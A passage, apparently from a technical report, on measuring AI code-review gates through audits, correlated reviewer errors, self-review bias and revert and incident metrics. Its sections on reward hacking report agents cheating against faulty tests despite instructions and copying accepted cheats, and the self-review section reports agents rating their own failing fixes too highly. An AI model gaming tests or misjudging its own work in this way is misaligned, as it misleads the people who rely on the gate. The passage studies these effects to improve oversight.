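People can also estimate the error rates of a gate in use by judging random samples of the changes it accepted and the changes it blocked. Unlike planted defects, these samples contain the faults that the author agent makes, in their usual proportions.

The gate in the running example accepted 900 of 1,000 changes and blocked 100. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of 200 accepted changes and find 10 defective (5%). They also examine all 100 blocked changes and find 55 defective. The team then applies the 5% rate to all 900 accepted changes to estimate how many are defective.

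| | Accepted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 5% of 900 = 45 | 55% of 100 = 55 | 100 |
| Sound | 95% of 900 = 855 | 45% of 100 = 45 | 900 |

The false acceptance rate is 45% (45 out of 100), and the false rejection rate is 5% (45 out of 900). The auditors filled in the table's inner cells, which were missing from the team's records.

Estimating the false acceptance rate requires auditing samples of both accepted and blocked changes. If the team audits only accepted changes, it learns that about 45 defective changes got through but not how many the gate stopped. The rate could then be anywhere from 31% (45 out of 145), if all 100 blocked changes were defective, to 100%, if none were. With an audit of only blocked changes, the team knows that the gate stopped 55 defective changes but can't tell whether that was all of them or a small fraction.

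The false acceptance rate is less precisely known than the false rejection rate. The audit found 10 defects in 200 accepted changes, so the true defect share is probably between 3% and 9%, or about 25 to 81 of the 900 accepted changes. The false acceptance rate could then be from 31% to 59%, even if the figure for blocked changes were exact. The false rejection rate depends mainly on the blocked sample and is probably between 4% and 6%. To narrow the range for false acceptance to about 38–52%, the team would have to audit around 800 accepted changes, probably over several months. The team can save some of this work by sampling more heavily from the changes most likely to be defective and then weighting the results, as Jarmak recommends for missed escalations.

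Auditors' mistakes can distort the estimate more than a small sample can. Suppose the auditors catch every real defect but also call 10% of sound changes defective. Among the 900 accepted changes, they would report about 131 defects instead of 45, and the estimated false acceptance rate would rise from 45% to 69%. The error is so large because sound changes greatly outnumber defective ones among accepted changes. METR's maintainers refused 32% of merged human changes, so 10% is not a pessimistic assumption if auditors only ask whether they would merge the change.

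The team can reduce this error by asking a narrower question and requiring evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail. It can also have two people judge some of the same changes to check their consistency. If the team knows from changes with known answers that its auditors wrongly judge 10% of sound changes defective, it can correct the result much as METR did. For example, if 5% of accepted changes are truly defective, the auditors would report 14.5%, and the team can recover the true share by calculating (14.5% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 5%.

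The auditors should not know what the gate decided, so the team should mix the approved and blocked changes together and remove the reviewer agent's comments. Each auditor also needs the version that the gate reviewed. If the author agent has since fixed a blocked change, an auditor who reads the fixed version will call it sound and count a correct block as a false rejection.

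## Shared errors between author and reviewer agents

Many gates require more than one opinion, such as a second approval or an agent vote like the Claude Code team's. Extra opinions help only if the agents make different mistakes. Two agents may miss the same defect because they run on the same model, one has read the other's reasoning, or both follow the same instructions. For example, if a task description omits time zones, an author agent may ignore them, and a reviewer that checks the code against that description may approve it.

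AI coding products often review changes that their own agents wrote. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 agent-written changes that had received an AI review. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 84% of cases, and a different product reviewed it in 18%, with some changes reviewed by both. One product can run on several models, so the share reviewed by the same model is unknown.

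### The joint miss rate

Let m₁ and m₂ be two reviewers' false acceptance rates on the same defective changes. The probability that both accept a defective change is:

P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + r·√[m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)]

The second term is the covariance of the two reviewers' errors, and r is their correlation. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and only the product remains. If both reviewers always miss the same defects, r is 1.

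If two reviewers each have a false acceptance rate of 45% and their errors are independent, both miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of defects. A correlation of 0.6 between their errors adds a covariance of 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 15 percentage points, so both miss about 35%.

The next table applies this to the running example, where 100 of 1,000 changes are defective and each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes. A change merges only if both reviewers approve it, and false rejections are as correlated between the reviewers as misses are.

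| Reviewers | Defective changes accepted | Sound changes refused | Defect share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 45 | 5% |
| Two, independent | 20 | 88 | 2.4% |
| Two, correlation 0.6 | 35 | 62 | 4.0% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 45 | 45 | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer catches only 10 of the 45 defects that the first one missed. Its false acceptance rate is 78% on those defects, compared with 45% on defects in general. A single reviewer's false acceptance rate can rise in the same way if the author agent checks its own work before submission, because the author removes the defects it can detect and leaves the rest to a reviewer with similar blind spots.

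### How strongly reviewers' errors are correlated

In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus at medium effort and Claude Haiku at high effort reviewed the same 55 defective changes.

| | Haiku accepts | Haiku refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Opus refuses | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| Total | 28 | 27 | 55 |

Both models missed the same 21 defects (38%). If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed about 13 (24%). The correlation between their errors is about 0.57, although with so few changes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.7. A gate that required both models to approve would have accepted 21 of the defective changes, compared with 26 for Opus alone.

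The shared model family is only one possible reason that reviewers make the same mistakes. Some defects are hard for any reviewer to catch. In this experiment, differences between the changes under review explained 56% of the variation in which defects reviewers caught, while the model and effort level explained 5%. Wrong labels also make reviewers look more alike, because two reviewers who rightly accept a sound change that was labelled defective are counted as making the same mistake. Here, 32 of the 55 labels are open to dispute.

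Models from different companies share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation:

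effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

By this formula, the nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 would be worth 1.25. The formula measures the information in an average of the votes, so the joint miss rate is the better measure for a gate that requires every reviewer's approval.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. A gate that escalates only when its reviewers disagree would have let these errors through. The exact correlation may not carry over to code review, because Kohli's judges did a different task and two-thirds of the items came from the groups on which people disagreed more.

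*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. A team that upgrades both of its reviewers may therefore lower each one's miss rate but gain less from adding the second. Models from different companies can also share errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

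Combining agents can still improve reliability when their errors are partly correlated. Software engineers have long tried to make critical systems safer by running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated this with agent-written programs and found that groups of versions were, on average, more reliable than single programs.

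### Reviews in the author's own conversation

An author agent can also review its own change without starting a new conversation, which saves time and money. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using fixes for real GitHub issues. GPT-5 wrote each fix and rated how likely it was to be correct. In a fresh context, it had about a 99% chance of rating a fix that passed the tests above one that failed. That fell to 92% when it rated the fix later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in one response, mainly because it gave failing fixes higher ratings than it did in a fresh context.

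Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered more than any statement about who wrote it. In a related test with insecure code, telling a model in a fresh context that the code was its own hardly changed the ratings.

A team that tests a self-reviewing agent on another model's code could miss this bias and wrongly conclude that reviews in the same conversation are safe. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's passing and failing fixes 99% of the time, even when the prompt presented them as Claude's own earlier work. The experiments used short conversations and somewhat older models, so the effect may differ in a long coding session.

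### When a second model helps

A reviewer with a fresh context does not see the author's conversation, but it is still the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared ten review set-ups on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total, and each set-up reviewed every piece three times.

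| Reviewer | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found per review | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | The conversation that produced the work | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | The same conversation and its first review | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, fresh context | The work and the original request | 22% | 27% |
| Claude, fresh context | The work only | 27% | 32% |
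| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work, with or without the request | 20–24% | 34–35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work, with or without the request | 25–29% | 29–31% |
| GPT-5.4 | The work, with or without the request | 38–40% | 28–29% |

A fresh context made no clear difference here, unlike in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues. Using a different model did not help by itself either, since Gemini Flash found no more errors than Claude did.

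Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews by dividing the number of planted errors that both found by the number that at least one found. Two fresh-context Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average. Claude's overlap with GPT-5.4 was 46.1%, and with Gemini Flash it was 36.5%. The overlap between Claude's fresh-context and same-conversation reviews was 59.9%, so changing the context hardly altered which errors Claude found.

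A lower overlap does not prove that two reviewers have different blind spots. If one finds 30 errors and the other finds 60, the overlap can't exceed 50%, even if the second reviewer finds all 30 of the first reviewer's errors.

A team that can run two reviews per change needs to know which pair finds the most errors. The next table shows how many planted errors at least one of the two reviews found when both reviewers saw only the work. The last two rows leave out one piece of work because a GPT-5.4 review of it failed.

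| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (57%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was within the margin of error. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Much of the gain may therefore come from adding a stronger reviewer, regardless of which model wrote the work.

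Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. The joint miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.3 for this mixed pair. That is weaker than the correlation between Opus and Haiku on the Django changes, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

The result also varied by type of work. On the Python modules, GPT-5.4, given the original request, found slightly more errors than fresh-context Claude (40% versus 37%), but a smaller share of its findings matched planted errors (36% versus 47%). The other models' advantage was clearest on the tutorials. A third reviewer, Gemini Pro, added only two errors to the 85 that Claude and GPT-5.4 had found.

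These figures are uncertain for several reasons. The mixed pair's 85 was its best result across combinations of runs, which ranged from 67 to 85, while pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 45 to 64. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Some findings counted as false may have been real defects that nobody had planted.

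Giving reviewers different instructions may also make them less alike, as Clinton argued about Anthropic's specialised reviewers. In a small case study, Song had three models audit two code libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and a system architect. The same model's findings from two viewpoints overlapped by 23% on average, while two models' findings from the same viewpoint overlapped by 15%. This suggests that changing the viewpoint reduces overlap and that changing the model reduces it more. But nobody checked whether the findings were correct, and false findings also lower the overlap.

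### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

An author agent can adapt to its reviewer even if nobody retrains the model. A team might revise the author's instructions every few weeks and keep the version with the highest acceptance rate. Suppose the reviewer accepts 95% of sound changes, 10% of changes with obvious defects and 80% of changes with subtle ones. The team tests two sets of instructions on 1,000 tasks each.

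| | Instructions A | Instructions B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 800 | 800 |
| Changes with obvious defects | 100 | 20 |
| Changes with subtle defects | 100 | 180 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 91% |
| Defect share of accepted changes | 10.6% | 16.1% |

Both versions produce 200 defective changes, but the team would choose B because the reviewer accepts more of B's changes. The merged code would get worse while the acceptance rate improved.

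*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly edits the code and prompts of AI agents and favours the versions that score well. In one run, it developed a coding agent and a code reviewer together on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The reviewer's verdicts, along with the benchmark's tests, helped guide the search for better coding agents. At set points, a new reviewer could replace the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of patches with known test results. After a replacement, the system discarded the old reviewer's scores.

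| Reviewers and patches | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Six earlier reviewers, all patches each judged | 89–100% | 82–100% |
| Final reviewer, all patches it judged | 35.0% | 20.8% |
| Earlier reviewers, 337 shared patches | 89% | 85% |
| Final reviewer, same 337 patches | 47% | 19% |

Comparing the reviewers on the patches they shared is fairer, because the full sets they judged had different failure rates. About 25% of all the patches the final reviewer judged were failing, compared with at most 14% for any earlier reviewer. The earlier reviewers accepted nearly every patch, and their balanced accuracy was 52%, close to chance. The final reviewer reached 64%, but it rejected more than half of the passing patches. If only the patches it accepted had been merged, 17% of merged patches would have been failing, compared with about 25% of those submitted.

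The best coding agent from this run solved 23 of 28 test tasks, compared with 21 for the best agent from a search without a reviewer. Strict review can't have caused this small difference, because the system found the agent while the lenient reviewers were still in place.

The researchers also tested a reviewer that never changed, using agents that write scientific papers. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the validation set, although it judged only 78% of human-written papers correctly. The 75 papers had no independent verdicts, so some may have deserved acceptance. But a reviewer that accepts every paper can't distinguish a better author from a worse one.

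Another paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues countered such leniency by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each group, but it judged 80% of human-written papers correctly, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates don't prove that a reviewer is fair, since one group may contain better papers.

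### How an accepted cheat changes later submissions

Author agents often see earlier changes and whether the gate accepted them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how such records affect agents that share a task, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat to pass it, and to report the issue if they could not complete the task.

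Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated if the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, but accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

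Rejecting a bad change gave only partial protection, because other agents could still follow its example. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a false acceptance rate below 1%, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated themselves. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the share of agents that cheated from 96% to 68%.

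The effect could carry over to a new problem. When agents continued in the same conversation with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the agents in those networks cheated on a second problem.

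These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary work. Honest agents could never pass the visible tests, so cheating was the only way to get a submission accepted. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The result still gives reason to doubt the assumption, used in the formulas in earlier sections, that the defect share of submitted changes, p, is separate from the gate's false acceptance rate. If author agents learn from accepted changes, one false acceptance can raise p for the changes that follow.

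When author agents copy earlier changes, their errors also come in clusters. Twenty defective changes that all imitate one earlier change provide less evidence about a reviewer's reliability than twenty unrelated ones, so margins of error that assume independent changes are too narrow. A team that tests its gate with planted defects should also keep them out of any record its author agents can read, since the agents may copy even the defects that the gate rejected.

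Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Early warnings from honest agents also helped. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

### Measuring dependence

To measure how much a second reviewer adds, a team can have both reviewers judge the same defective changes and compare the share that both accept with the product of their miss rates, as in the Opus and Haiku example. Overall agreement doesn't measure this, because two accurate reviewers will agree on most changes by being right. It also helps to compare changes of similar difficulty where possible, since a mixture of easy and hard defects produces correlated errors by itself.

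Detecting a link between an author's errors and its reviewer's requires error rates for each author-reviewer pair. In this invented example, agents built on models A and B each review their own defective changes and the other's, always in a fresh context.

| | Reviewer A's false acceptance rate | Reviewer B's false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Author A's defective changes | 60% | 40% |
| Author B's defective changes | 50% | 45% |

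Reviewer A is weaker than reviewer B by 20 points on author A's changes but by only 5 points on author B's. A difference in overall reviewing ability should produce about the same gap on both sets of changes, so the extra 15 points suggest that reviewers are more likely to miss defects from an author that uses their own model.

A single row or column would not support that conclusion. Reviewer A's 60% and 50% may differ just because author A's defects are harder to find. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had this problem when they compared comments by one reviewer, CodeRabbit. It suggested restructuring the code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's changes and 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's, but the changes themselves may have caused the difference.

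Khullar and colleagues made a table of this kind in their test of self-review. For each pair of models, they calculated how much the ratings rose when the code appeared as the reviewer's own earlier work instead of in a fresh context. Ratings rose most when models rated their own code, and averaging over all pairs would have hidden most of the effect.

Pairwise comparisons need many labelled changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference in the example, a team would need about 350 defective changes from each author. A team with fewer can still count the defects that both reviewers missed, and that count determines how much a second approval helps.

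## Reverts, incidents and other outcomes after merging

A team can also judge its gate by what happens to changes after they are merged. If many are defective, some will fail in use, and the team will have to revert or repair them. These outcomes can expose problems that no test or reviewer anticipated, but they also depend on how the team releases, monitors and repairs its software.

### Four outcome measures

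Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in a month and releases them in 200 deployments of five changes each. Its checks find 160 defects before release, and users and engineers find another 40 in the live product.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Merged changes later undone ÷ merged changes | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Incident rate | Merged changes that cause a production failure ÷ merged changes | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |
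| Change failure rate | Deployments that need an urgent fix or rollback ÷ deployments | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Share of defects that escape | Defects found in production ÷ all defects found | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The third measure comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which calls it the "change fail rate". Despite the name, it counts deployments, not individual changes. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a deployment of five changes fails about 5% of the time and a deployment of ten fails almost 10% of the time. This matters because coding agents seem to increase commits faster than releases. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Each release would then contain about 2.2 times as many commits, and the change fail rate could roughly double even if the code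 were no worse.

Definitions also vary between tools and over time. The open-source dashboard Apache DevLake, according to its *DORA* documentation, divides the number of deployments affected by incidents by the total number of deployments. This calculation leaves out a quick rollback for which nobody declared an incident, which DORA's own definition would count. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) describes how DORA's metrics have changed in name, definition and scope since 2014. A team should therefore check the definitions before it compares rates from different years.

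### Delay, attribution and unnoticed defects

A team may revert a change within minutes if it breaks the build, but a fault in backup software might not appear until a customer tries to restore lost data. The change failure rate reaches its final value soonest of the four measures because it counts only failures that need immediate attention, but for the same reason it misses failures that take longer to appear. The count of escaped defects can keep growing for as long as people use the code.

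The delay between a merge and its revert can make a growing team appear to improve. Suppose a team always reverts 2% of its changes, each about a month after the merge. It merges 1,000 changes in June and 1,300 in July. If it divides July's 20 reverts by July's 1,300 merges, its revert rate appears to fall to about 1.5%, even though the 20 reverts undid changes from June.

To judge a gate, a team also has to trace each failure to a particular change. A team that rolls back a deployment of five changes because one is faulty might record five reverts. Some incidents result from two changes together, such as one that removes a setting and another that starts to rely on it, and each may have been sound when its reviewer saw it.

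Researchers who study public repositories have to infer the connection between a merged change and a later revert. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days each. It identified the file that each change had altered most, then searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. By this measure, projects reverted 11.5% of human-written changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The search could also match commits that reverted somebody else's work in the same file, which would inflate the rates for busy files. It would miss rewrites whose commit messages never mention a revert.

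Companies have better records, but these still depend on someone finding the cause of an incident. North's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an AI reviewer at Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data. If the written analysis of an incident names a change, Rewind's system checks whether the AI approved it. But many incidents are not caused by a merged change. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that most of the largest outages at Intercom, which makes customer-service software, came from infrastructure problems, unexpected customer behaviour or failures at other companies. A total that includes these outages can rise or fall for reasons that no review gate could affect.

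Industry-wide figures have the same weakness. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders in which 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code. Separate data from 22,000 developers showed a 31.3% rise in changes merged without review. paddo points out that neither source links reviewed changes to their later failures, so the figures don't establish whether the missing reviews caused the incidents.

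Some defects never lead to a revert or an incident report because nobody notices them. Bates describes a change at Customer.io that would have sent users' names and email addresses to an external service that needed only their IDs and activity data. The service would have stored the extra data. The code passed its tests and would probably have run without any visible problem. The company's AI reviewer caught the mistake, but if the change had merged, the incident rate would have stayed the same until somebody looked at the stored data. Likewise, the Codex change to wavesurfer.js that failed to store frequency data does no obvious harm, so users have little reason to report it.

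A team that improves its monitoring will find more escaped defects and may log more incidents, even if its code is getting better. An audit of accepted changes avoids this problem, because the auditors look for defects whether or not anything has failed.

### Reverts measure repairs as well as defects

A team that finds a defect after merging can revert the change, switch off the feature or "fix forward" by merging another change that corrects the defect. Only the first option counts as a revert. In the next table, the team merges 1,000 changes in each period and finds defects in 30 of them.

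| Period | Reverted | Switched off or fixed forward | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Reverting becomes easier | 24 | 6 | 2.4% |
| Agents write quick fixes | 3 | 27 | 0.3% |

The revert rate more than doubles in the second period and falls by 70% in the third, but the merged code is equally defective in all three. Teams also revert correct changes, for example because a product launch was rescheduled.

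Counting later fixes along with reverts can show patterns that a revert rate alone would not show. For example, a study by Rahman and Shihab, as summarised by Barnett, found that developers modify agents' code less often than human-written code, but that the modifications are more often corrections.

A count of all later edits is too broad because it includes ordinary development. Dividing that count by the size of the original change can also mislead. Kraishan found a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code's changes and 5.3 for human changes. But the median Claude Code change had 495 lines, while the median human change had 52. At those sizes, a single follow-up commit works out to about 0.2 per 100 lines for Claude Code and 1.9 for humans, so much of the gap could come from size.

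### The Claude Code team's figures

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in September than in June, for example 24 out of 2,000 instead of 20 out of 1,000. Users may therefore have met just as many faulty changes, even though each change was less likely to be reverted.

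Wang says the team uses reverts and incidents as a "guardrail" while it reduces the time people spend reviewing. It measures that time by the number of human approvals and comments per change and by how long changes wait for a person. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it. This is a sensible use of the two rates, because a rise is a reason to stop and investigate even if its cause is unclear.

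The guardrail is less reliable when another change is lowering the rates at the same time. Suppose better author agents alone would have lowered the revert rate from 2% to 1%, but reducing human review raised it to 1.2%. The team would see a 40% fall and no reason to stop reducing review, even though the rate would have fallen further without the reduction.

The fall could also have happened even if the gate did not improve. In the running example, 10% of submitted changes and 5% of accepted ones are defective. If the author agent improves until only 6% of its submitted changes are defective, 2.9% of the changes the same gate accepts will be defective, a fall of 41%.

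The revert rate also depends on other layers of the team's process. The merge queue and checks before submission can prevent reverts by catching problems before the merge, and feature flags can let engineers switch off a faulty feature instead of reverting the change. The team also invested heavily in making mistakes quick to undo, which could have raised the number of reverts. Changes may also have become smaller, with a feature that once took one change now taking three. A comparison of June with September combines all of these effects.

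According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. These tests measure the gate against real failures more directly than the revert rate does, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and traced.

### What three companies report

Intercom, Vercel and Customer.io all let AI approve some changes without a person, and each has published good results. Each company reported on a system it had built and chose what to count.

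| Company | Changes approved without a person | Outcome for those changes | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Over 19% | No reverts in a pilot of more than 100 | None |
| Vercel | 58% in one codebase | No reverts among 671 in the trial | 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, 2 reverted |
| Customer.io | Over 60% | No incidents after 500 | None |

Intercom's best-known figures are its revert rates for backend changes, which were 0.53% for those written by AI and 5.39% for those written by people. For the frontend, the part of the product that users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them, so they don't show that AI approval is ten times safer than human approval. Intercom's post blurs this distinction by describing the first group as AI-written code "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline"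 and the second as human-written and human-approved.

Humans probably approved most of the AI-written changes. Intercom reports that agents wrote more than 93% of the changes in its two main codebases, and that AI approved just over 19%. Even if agents wrote every change that AI approved, people approved about 74 of every 93 agent-written changes, or 80%. The 0.53% is therefore weak evidence about the AI reviewer, unless the revert figures come from a period with a very different mix.

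The comparison between agents and people is doubtful too. People wrote fewer than 7% of the changes, and these may have been the difficult ones that nobody wanted to give to an agent. In Kraishan's data, agents' revert rates ranged from about half to 1.3 times the human rate, far above the one tenth at Intercom. Those agents date from 2025 and worked on public projects, but the contrast suggests that the choice of tasks explains much of Intercom's gap.

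Intercom also argues that human review doesn't guarantee safety, because people had approved all the product changes that caused past outages. That is true, but if every change needs human approval, people will have approved every change that causes an outage, whether reviewers stopped 99% of the bad changes or none of them.

Vercel has the best comparison of the three, although engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed. It decided in advance to stop the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if engineers' opinion turned negative. The first limit would have caught only a very large rise in reverts. If 58% of changes skipped review and Vercel reverted the usual 1.7% of the others, it would have had to revert about 7.6% of the unreviewed changes to reach that limit, which is about 19 times the rate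 for low-risk changes that people reviewed. Vercel also set a stricter limit of 1% for the unreviewed changes, which is much more useful.

Rollbacks at Vercel fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. The company traced each rollback to the change that triggered it, and none of those changes had been automatically approved. The fall itself is weak evidence. Ten weeks at each rate would give 28 and 19 rollbacks, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

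### No incidents in 500 changes

Customer.io's AI approved 500 changes over three months without a production incident. To find how high the true incident rate could be, let r be the chance that an approved change causes an incident. If the changes are independent, the chance of no incidents in 500 is (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − r)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.6%

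If a company sees no incidents in 500 merged changes, the 95% upper limit on its incident rate is about 0.6%. At that rate, it would expect three incidents in 500 changes but would still see none about one time in twenty. With a cut-off of 2.5% instead of 5%, the limit rises to about 0.7%. When there are no incidents, the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of changes.

Whether 0.6% is reassuring depends on the ordinary incident rate, which Bates does not give. If the 500 changes were 60% of all those merged in the period, the company merged about 830. Suppose one change in 830, or 0.12%, typically caused an incident before AI approval. At that rate, 500 changes would pass without an incident 55% of the time. The incident rate under the AI gate could be five times as high and still be consistent with the result. To bring the upper limit down to 0.12%, the company would need about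 2,500 changes without an incident, which would take 15 months at the same pace.

A fair comparison would probably use an even lower ordinary rate, because Customer.io sends risky changes to people. Bates doesn't define "incident" or say how long the company monitored each change. Faults in changes from the last week of the period had little time to appear.

By the same calculation, the 95% upper limit on the revert rate for Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes is about 0.45%. Vercel gives 0.6%, using a more cautious method. Both are above the 0.39% rate for the reviewed changes, so the trial rules out a large increase in reverts but not a small one.

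### Stronger ways to link a gate to outcomes

A team can first run the gate without letting it decide anything, while people review every change as before. Vercel began this way and spent about three weeks adjusting its risk classifier. Rewind did so for a week across more than 400 repositories and required 90% agreement with people before the AI's approvals could take effect. Over a period that included the first week of live use, people agreed with about 99% of the AI approvals they also reviewed.

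This design shows what the gate would have decided on the team's real changes and puts no users at risk. But the agreement figure is easy to inflate. Rewind's AI posted its verdicts during the trial, so people could read them before deciding, and many of the changes were one-line version updates, which people would nearly always approve. It is better to hide the verdicts until the reviewer has decided and to report agreement separately for routine and unusual changes.

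A silent trial also can't show what would happen without human review, because people still stop some bad changes. Suppose the gate would accept 800 changes, of which 40 are defective, and people stop 25 of the defective ones. At most 15 can cause incidents, but all 40 would have merged if the gate had decided alone. The team should therefore examine every change that the gate would have accepted but a person refused. The trial saves no human time, and the AI reviews cost extra, about $0.73 each at Rewind according to North.

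A team can measure the effect of removing human review by randomly choosing half of the changes its gate approves and sending those to a person as well. Meta could run this kind of trial on RADAR. The team has to compare the two groups as assigned, even if engineers request a human review for some changes assigned to go without one. Otherwise, the comparison will have the same selection problem that made Vercel's uncertain.

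The number of changes a team needs to study depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the incident rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a team needs about 23,500 changes in each group. Anthropic's main shared codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September and could supply that many within days if most were eligible. Vercel's codebase receives just over 400 a week and would need more than two years. A smaller team can choose a more common outcome, such as any revert or corrective fix within 90 days, and would need about 2,200 changes per group to detect a rise in that rate from 5% to 7%.

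Changes can also affect one another, for example when author agents copy earlier work that the gate accepted. A team can reduce this problem by assigning whole projects, rather than single changes, to a review path, but it then needs a larger sample. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two safety trials of this general kind at Meta, for a tool that drafts fixes for reviewers' comments. Meta changed the tool's interface after investigating the early results. The second trial found no regressions, so Meta released the tool to all its engineers. These trials mainly checked that reviews didn't take longer, but a trial of a gate would also have to track the code after it is merged.

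A team that can't randomise can raise its risk threshold in stages. Suppose a gate approves the safest quarter of changes, 10,000 a month, with a revert rate of 0.2%. The team then extends it to the safest half, and the 10,000 added changes have a revert rate of 0.6%. The overall rate is now 0.4%, which looks low but doesn't show whether the extension did harm. The team should compare the added changes with changes in the same risk band from the months before, when people reviewed them. If the earlier changes also had a revert rate of 0.6%, removing human review made no visible difference. If theirs was 0.3%, the revert rate has doubled. Adams and colleagues published no such comparison for Meta's move of RADAR's threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile.

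Anything else that changed in the same month could distort the result. A team with several repositories can reduce this risk by extending the threshold in some of them first, ideally in random order, and using the others as a comparison. It can also compare changes just below the threshold with changes just above it, which have almost the same risk but different reviewers. Both methods are less disruptive than a randomised trial. The second uses only the few changes near the threshold, so its result may not apply to much safer or riskier ones.

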